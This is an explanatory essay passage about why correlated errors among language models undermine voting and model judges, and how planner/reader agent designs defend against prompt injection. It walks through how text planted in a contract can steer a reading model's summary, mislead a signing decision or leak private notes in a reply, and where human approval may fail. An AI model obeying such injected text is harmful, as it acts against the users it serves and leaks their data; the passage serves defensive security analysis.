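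Different language models tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not fully independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on a much larger scale than anyone had tried with human overseers. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random guesses. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

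Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and designs. A group of strong models may therefore be less varied than their names suggest. Some of the agreement could be harmless, because when the official answer to a question is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer are all marked wrong. But this is unlikely to explain why models from the same company agree more.

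Suppose a company asks two models the same question about its contract, with four possible answers, and trusts the result if they agree. Each model is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so their agreed answers are wrong about 2 per cent of the time. But suppose they tend to find the same questions difficult, so that both are wrong on 10 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. Their agreed answers are then wrong about 8 per cent of the time, four times as often as the company would expect if it assumed independence, even without an attack.

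The same weakness affects models that judge other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the rest, that model overrated weaker models because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. It also marked stronger models down when they were right and it was wrong. Outsiders can also deliberately mislead model judges, so replacing a human overseer with a model doesn't remove the need for security amplification.

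### A planner that never opens the document

Many companies now use language models as agents, which can act through tools such as email or a payment system. An agent that reads a document may follow text that somebody wrote to look like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is the closest thing in current software to the lawyer's paragraph on page 31, and voting does just as little to stop it.

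*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a defence that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. It uses two models and a piece of ordinary software. A planning model can use tools but never reads text from outside, while a reading model reads that text but has no tools. The ordinary software passes material between them. Suppose the company's owner asks for a summary of the supply contract and wants her accountant to receive it:

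1. The planning model sees only her request. It writes a plan to fetch the contract as #1, ask the reading model to summarize #1, store the result as #2, and email #2 to the accountant.
2. The reading model reads the whole contract, including the lawyer's paragraph, and writes a summary.
3. The software puts the summary in place of #2 and sends the email. The planning model never sees it.

The lawyer's paragraph can change the summary, but it can't add a payment or a second recipient, because the planning model chose the steps without access to the paragraph. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) states this guarantee more precisely for a similar system. Outside text may affect the contents of a message but not the decision to send it.

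In this version the planning model never receives the contents of the contract. *SPA* (2026) describes a design that restricts the reading model's answers to a fixed format for each step. The reading model receives a question and the material it needs, but no other part of the plan, and must reply in that format. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the lawyer can influence which word the model returns but cannot get a persuasive paragraph into the answer. A list of permitted messages gives a low-bandwidth overseer the same kind of protection.

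The method resembles meta-execution in that both let a worker handle text through a reference without opening it. This comparison is an interpretation, though, and the two methods also differ in major ways.

| | Meta-execution | Planning model and reading model |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the outside text | Many workers, who each open a fragment | One model, which may read all of it |
| What limits the damage if the text misleads a reader | Other workers' steps and checks | The reader has no tools |
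| What the method tries to protect | The group's judgement | The choice of actions |
| Why anyone should trust it | A successful attack is harder to find | Ordinary software enforces the rules |

The newer method is designed to prevent harm even if outside text takes over the model that reads it, rather than to protect that model. This is easier to achieve, and it gives firmer guarantees than Christiano could offer, because a program can enforce which text goes where. It also blocks one form of Langlois's attack, since instructions in the contract can't add steps to the plan.

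But the owner mainly wanted to know whether to sign, and that answer still comes from a model that has read the lawyer's paragraph. If the reading model falsely reports that the company's losses are limited, the planning model cannot detect the error. The owner may then sign a contract that ruins her company, even if every action in the plan is exactly what she asked for. For questions like this, the two-model design leaves most of Christiano's problem unsolved.

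### What the protection costs

The test results for these systems concern their actions. AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, gives agents a variety of tasks in which the material may contain prompt injections. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026) used it to compare ordinary agents with agents that track where each piece of information came from and ask for a person's approval only when an action would break a rule about that information. The tracking agents completed as many tasks as an ordinary agent that relied on human approval, and made about 38 to 67 requests for every 100 the ordinary agent made.

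No attack succeeded in these tests, partly because the researchers assumed strict rules and a human reviewer who stops every harmful action that comes up for approval. This reviewer is the kind of overseer Christiano worried about, one who has to judge requests that an attacker may have influenced. Fewer requests should make it easier to judge each one carefully, but the tests can't show how often a real reviewer would approve a harmful request that looks convincing.

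The separation also makes agents less useful for some work. According to *Twin Agent* (2026), designs that fix the plan in advance are less suited to long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep adjusting its approach to the results. A programmer who runs a test, for example, reads the error message to decide what to do next, and an attacker may have written part of that message. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with the supply contract. Before opening it, the planning model can arrange to check the fees, the notice period and the limit on losses, but not a clause that nobody expected.

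The system could let the reading model report that the contract contains something unusual, so that the planning model can make a new plan. Some designs pass limited information back in this way. But the planning model then depends on what the short report includes, and the lawyer gains some influence over the plan. This is a version of the dilemma about large and small pieces that Dai described in 2018.

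A planning model that reads nothing from outside can still do harm by passing on something it hasn't seen. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a case in which the reading model receives a user's private notes and an email from a stranger, and has to write a reply. An honest reply would depend only on the email. If the email misleads the reading model, the reply may include private information, and the planning model will send it. The software can prevent this by marking everything the reading model writes with access to the notes as private and refusing to send it to a stranger, but this also blocks the honest reply.
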